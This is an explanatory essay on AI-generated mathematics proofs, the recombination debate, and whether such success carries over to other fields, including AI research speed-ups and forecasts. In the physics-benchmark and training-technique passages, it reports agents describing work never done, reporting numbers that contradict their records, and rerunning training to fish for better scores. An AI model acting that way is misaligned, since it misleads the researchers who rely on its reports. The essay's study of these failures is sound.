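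Specialists disagreed less about this proof than their comments suggest. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark, on its originality. The paper containing the proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for picking out numbers with particular factors. The number theorist Alexander Dunn calls the proof a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues also quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

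The proof uses mostly old techniques, although Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of these techniques, but the model found how to get from them to the result. Radziwiłł described the implications as "staggering", because most of the known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

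#### One technique in two distant problems

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a personal speciality in OpenAI's results. It is a trick for studying manifolds, which are spaces that look flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. The trick replaces the manifold with an object made of many layers, which mathematicians can then study using ergodic theory, the mathematics of long-run averages. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun about the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work.

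The trick and both papers appear in the solutions to OpenAI's problems 207 and 335, which Sauer says "could not be farther apart". This is a very clear case of recombination, since Sauer could name the source. Yet Sauer was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative", and the person who knew the trick best had not thought of using it on these problems.

#### A code that an expert did not recognise

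OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits the claim of recombination less well. The conjecture implies that many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are very hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a repetitive way of writing down a solution so that checking a few bits can reveal a mistake. The standard "long code" records the answer to every yes-or-no question about a label, so encoding one of ten labels takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bits.

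Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had spent most of her career working towards a proof of the conjecture, read the paper on the evening of its release. In messages published by Aaronson, her husband, she said that the paper introduces a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive structure, unlike the long code or its shorter relatives. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. A first reading could miss a connection to earlier work, but Moshkovitz was well placed to recognize a familiar construction.

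### Whether recombination is a lesser kind of discovery

Human mathematicians also work largely by recombination. Sauer mentions the common saying that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. Mathematicians regard Grigori Perelman's 2002–2003 proof of the Poincaré conjecture as one of the great achievements of their subject. Its main tool was Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier, though Perelman had to work out how to continue when the flow broke down.

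The hard part is finding a combination that works. If a field has 1,000 techniques, there are about 500,000 ways to choose two of them and 166 million ways to choose three, even before deciding how to fit them together. Almost all of these are useless. A specialist who knows fifty techniques well can consider only 1,225 pairs. A language model has read about nearly all 1,000 techniques, so it has an advantage even if it judges any particular pair no better than the specialist does. Solving two problems with Sauer's trick is the kind of success one would expect from such breadth.

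New ideas differ in how far they depart from earlier work. The proof of the zero-free strip mainly combined existing methods. Sauer's trick was applied to problems on which its inventor had not tried it. Claude's chain of lifts replaced a part of Stepanov's method that does not exist for whole numbers, which is similar to what Perelman did for Ricci flow. Calling that chain "mere recombination" would be fair only if one said the same of most admired human proofs.

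A more radical kind of idea changes which questions people ask. Around 1830, Évariste Galois used the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain why no general formula solves equations of degree five, and the theory that grew from this is now part of most areas of mathematics. None of the AI proofs described here has had that effect, although new theories often take decades to show their value. AI has probably not yet produced an idea of this kind, but very few human mathematicians ever do.

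Results found with AI have already been used to produce further results. Alpöge started from an argument in an AI-written paper, Axiom Math then extended the method that Alpöge and Claude had found, and Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the one on the zero-free strip. This counts against a weaker version of the recombination claim, in which models will run out of useful combinations once they have tried the existing techniques together. That version assumes that models never add to the supply of techniques.

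### Questions, theories and explanations

Mathematicians do more than solve open problems. Nicholas Williams, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that they also have to study a subject closely enough to decide which conjectures are worth making. In every case described here, a person posed the problem or chose it for the model, and people had been judging why the famous problems mattered for a century or more. The proofs of 2026 are therefore not evidence that models can pose good questions, though they may be able to.

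People also value a hard problem for the theory they build while trying to solve it. Weil had to rework the foundations of algebraic geometry to complete the finite-field proof. He then proposed more general conjectures that led others to develop new tools for decades. Stepanov's later proof for curves needed little more than polynomials. If a machine had found Stepanov's proof first, mathematicians would have had the theorem sooner but might have had less reason to develop the geometry.

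Mathematicians disagreed sharply in November about whether a proof without an explanation is worth publishing. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that it was "completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. In the Persiflage post, Calegari asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it away instead. He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. A reader added that no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, an enormous human proof that mathematicians nevertheless accept.

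Calegari suggested that Alpöge had almost literally "discovered" the proof, like someone who finds the right book in Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible text. He later agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement. The comparison also makes the search sound easier than it was, because such a library contains far more nonsense than proofs, and finding the right book in it is as hard as writing it.

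The October papers can be difficult to learn from even when they are correct. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI, partly because it relied on earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. Henry Wilton said in Proofs and Prompts that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly, and he expected mathematicians to need months to digest them. Torres says that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the formal Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in the paper. Someone who studied the paper would not necessarily learn why the theorem is true.

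Models can nonetheless help explain proofs. When Moshkovitz needed a clear statement of what one part of the Unique Games proof achieved, OpenAI's Astra assembled one from claims scattered through the paper. Less than two weeks after the October release, Terence Tao published a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros do not exist. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to explore such arguments through an older problem, proving that only nine number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation. He wanted them to use AI to improve human understanding of mathematics rather than replace it.

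Calegari tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, and ended the post on the Riemann hypothesis by writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." People and machines may well do that work together, as they already are with Rubinstein's guide. Wilton complains that the models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available, while OpenAI's papers name no authors and do not go through journals. Those papers depend heavily on the work of people who never wrote a prompt, because the training text contains their methods, conjectures and many of their explanations.

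## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other fields

A mathematician's finished product is a piece of writing, so a machine that writes the right symbols has produced a whole proof. After a machine designs a perfect bridge, someone still has to build it. Mathematics also requires no experiments, because the axioms already determine the answer, and once a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it quickly and exactly.

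These advantages help in training too. Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs many attempts and a reliable score for each. A proof checker might check 256 attempts in an afternoon. A laboratory running 256 month-long chemistry experiments one at a time would need 21 years.

Before the proofs of autumn 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were strongest where they could write code to explore a problem, for instance to look for a counterexample to an inequality. Litt found them weak in algebraic geometry and number theory, where code often doesn't help. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, so a subject that looks unsuitable for AI may not stay that way for long.

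Litt thought the main obstacle in mathematics was the same as in every other field, which was that models couldn't do work that takes a person six months. If he is right, whatever helped models overcome this obstacle in mathematics should help in other fields. But if models succeeded mainly because their work could be checked exactly, they should do much worse in fields where it can't be.

### Two readings of the mathematical record

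In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He includes AI research in this category and fears that AI will soon become much better at making AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think most evaluations of that possibility are misleading because they use tasks where success is easy to verify.

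Both readings could be right, because Yudkowsky's prediction covers only what people can test. People disagree about how much important work can be tested, and whether skill at testable work also improves the rest. The table roughly compares several fields.

| Field | What shows whether the work is good | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a proof checker | seconds to hours |
| Expert questions | an answer key | seconds |
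| Software | tests, then a maintainer's judgement | minutes to days |
| Persuasion | what the listener thinks or does afterwards | minutes to weeks |
| AI research | test scores, then researchers' judgement | hours to months |
| Experimental science | experiments, then scientists' judgement | weeks to years |

### Software, expert questions and persuasion

Software is the closest of these fields to mathematics, because a computer can test a program. But a program can pass its tests and still be badly organised, and the tests may be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

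In October, the coding company Cognition set a stricter standard with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model is better than a typical programmer. But it does suggest that writing code an experienced colleague would accept is still much harder for models than writing code that runs.

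Models have improved greatly on expert questions with known answers. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), a test covering many disciplines, was published, the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 74.2% using tools. Probably no single person could do as well across so many subjects, which would make the model superhuman in Cunningham's strong sense. But somebody knew the answer to every question, so even a perfect score would only match the best person on each one, and wouldn't show whether a model can answer questions that no person can.

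Persuasion is a better test of whether AI can exceed people where results can't be checked exactly, since no program can certify that an argument will convince someone. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This finding counts against the idea that superhuman performance requires a formal checker like Lean. It counts less against Yudkowsky's version, because a donation is a clear outcome that comes soon after the conversation. Persuading people also differs from being right, so the finding is weak evidence that models have good judgement on questions experts can't settle.

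### Research in the physical sciences

An open scientific question has no answer key, but a scientist working on it usually knows what a good answer must include. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) used that knowledge to test AI agents on research in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to an existing paper and the conditions that any follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents then wrote 15 follow-up papers each.

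None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

The first result is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Other scientists attempting the same follow-ups might also have missed a condition, especially one that reflected the first scientist's own plans. The integrity failures are more informative because they don't depend on how demanding the conditions were. Lean would reject a proof with an invented step, but a physics paper that reports a simulation that was never run can look exactly like an accurate one, so a reader has to check the records or repeat the work to tell the difference.

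Laboratory work adds delays that better reasoning can't remove. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The models that beat neuroscientists on BrainBench could predict which result a study had found, but researchers still had to run the study. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They think people should look for ways to make testing faster instead of treating its current speed as fixed.

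### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI research is partly testable. Developers can measure how quickly a model trains and how well it performs, but they also have to decide which ideas to test in expensive experiments. The field matters especially because a machine that was very good at AI research might find ways to make AI better at everything else.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and estimated how fast the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

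| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, and without AI's help it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this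 year.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but weak evidence that the resulting models are improving equally fast at open-ended work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

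OpenAI reports similarly mixed results for its agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). People can test such code, so whether work can be checked doesn't by itself explain where agents succeed.

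In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

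By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

Things may have changed between October and November, but the two statements could also both be true. A company can release models more often without improving them faster, and AI can do a lot of useful work while the remaining problems get harder. Kavukcuoglu gave no new measurement of progress, so the October report is the better evidence of how fast Google DeepMind's models were improving up to October.

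### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better methods. Suppose computing power used to supply a share $s$ of progress and is growing no faster than before. If progress as a whole doubles, methods must improve $m$ times as fast, where

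$$s + (1-s)\,m = 2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

$m$ is 2.5 if computing power supplied a third of the earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra considers this range reasonable, but widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share in it.

Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if computing power stays the same, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work done. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that researchers may now have to get about ten times as much done. That is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

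The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If researchers' work had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would require about 3.7 times as much work instead of 6.25 times. People's reports of their own productivity are also unreliable. Litt suspected that mathematicians were overstating how much models helped them, because finding a lemma faster doesn't necessarily help anyone have a good idea.

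A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with nearly all of a researcher's work. If a researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, and a share $u$ of their time goes on things AI doesn't speed up at all, their total speed-up can't exceed $1/u$. At $u = 0.5$ the limit is twofold, and a tenfold speed-up requires $u$ to be no more than 0.1. So open-ended judgement takes up at most a tenth of researchers' time, or AI speeds that up too, or the total speed-up is smaller than Cotra suggests.

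### What agents do with an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the part of AI research that is hardest to check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

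The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, so a lack of new ideas was not the only problem. The agents proposed research directions much like those the authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

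A missing check doesn't fully explain the failure, because the agents had a fairly good signal that something was wrong and didn't use it well. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

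Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence about the models available in the summer of 2026 than about those available in December.

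Agents can also fail at AI research when there is a numerical score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each try to invent a training technique using 3,000 GPU-hours. They compared the results to a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method produced no gain. Sol's method produced 15% of the human technique's gain after they adjusted for its slower training, and it seemed to copy earlier work.

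Both agents then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If chance typically moves a score by 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Repetition doesn't help with a proof checker, which rejects an invalid proof every time. Ideas in AI research can also be tested, but the tests are noisy and expensive.

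Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data still fell short of its result. An agent can therefore know an idea and still have difficulty carrying it out.

Agents have beaten human experts on narrower problems with a fixed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues' examples include speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. The contrast supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that scores on such problems are a poor guide to how well agents do open-ended research. But AI could still greatly speed up research, because people can choose the questions and recognise the dead ends while agents do the engineering.

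### Why forecasts differ by two decades

The most optimistic and most cautious forecasts of AI progress concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had polled experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

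| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if it happens this century |
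| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | the same | median 2047, if it happens this century |

The first milestone involves only one profession, so someone could expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and still expect some other jobs to take much longer to automate. The second milestone is harder to reconcile with the panel's dates. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals in nearly every office job, and the AI Futures Project gives such an AI a substantial chance of arriving about twenty years before the panel's median dates.

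Some of the gap is unrelated to whether success in mathematics carries over. The panel answered before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is the kind of evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's view. The panel's milestone also requires success in every occupation, so difficulty in a single one would delay it.

The rest depends largely on transfer to other fields, in two stages. First, the AI Futures Project's argument requires AI research to be testable enough for machines to take it over, including the choice of what to investigate. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This supports the argument but does not settle it, for the same reasons that apply to METR's figures. Second, the automated researchers would have to find ways of making AI good at work with slow or unclear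 feedback, such as running a company or treating patients. They wouldn't need an automatic checker like Lean for every profession if they could build models that learned from as few examples as people do.

Someone who expects both stages to go quickly will think the panel's dates are far too late. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Someone who doubts the first stage has reason to expect progress to slow when it reaches the decisions people still make. Someone who doubts only the second can expect superhuman AI researchers well before superhuman managers or doctors.

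Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with newer models. If the original authors start accepting the agents' papers, the case for a lasting gap in AI research will be much weaker. If the original authors keep rejecting the papers while the agents' scores on checkable tasks keep rising, a forecast that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 will be hard to defend.
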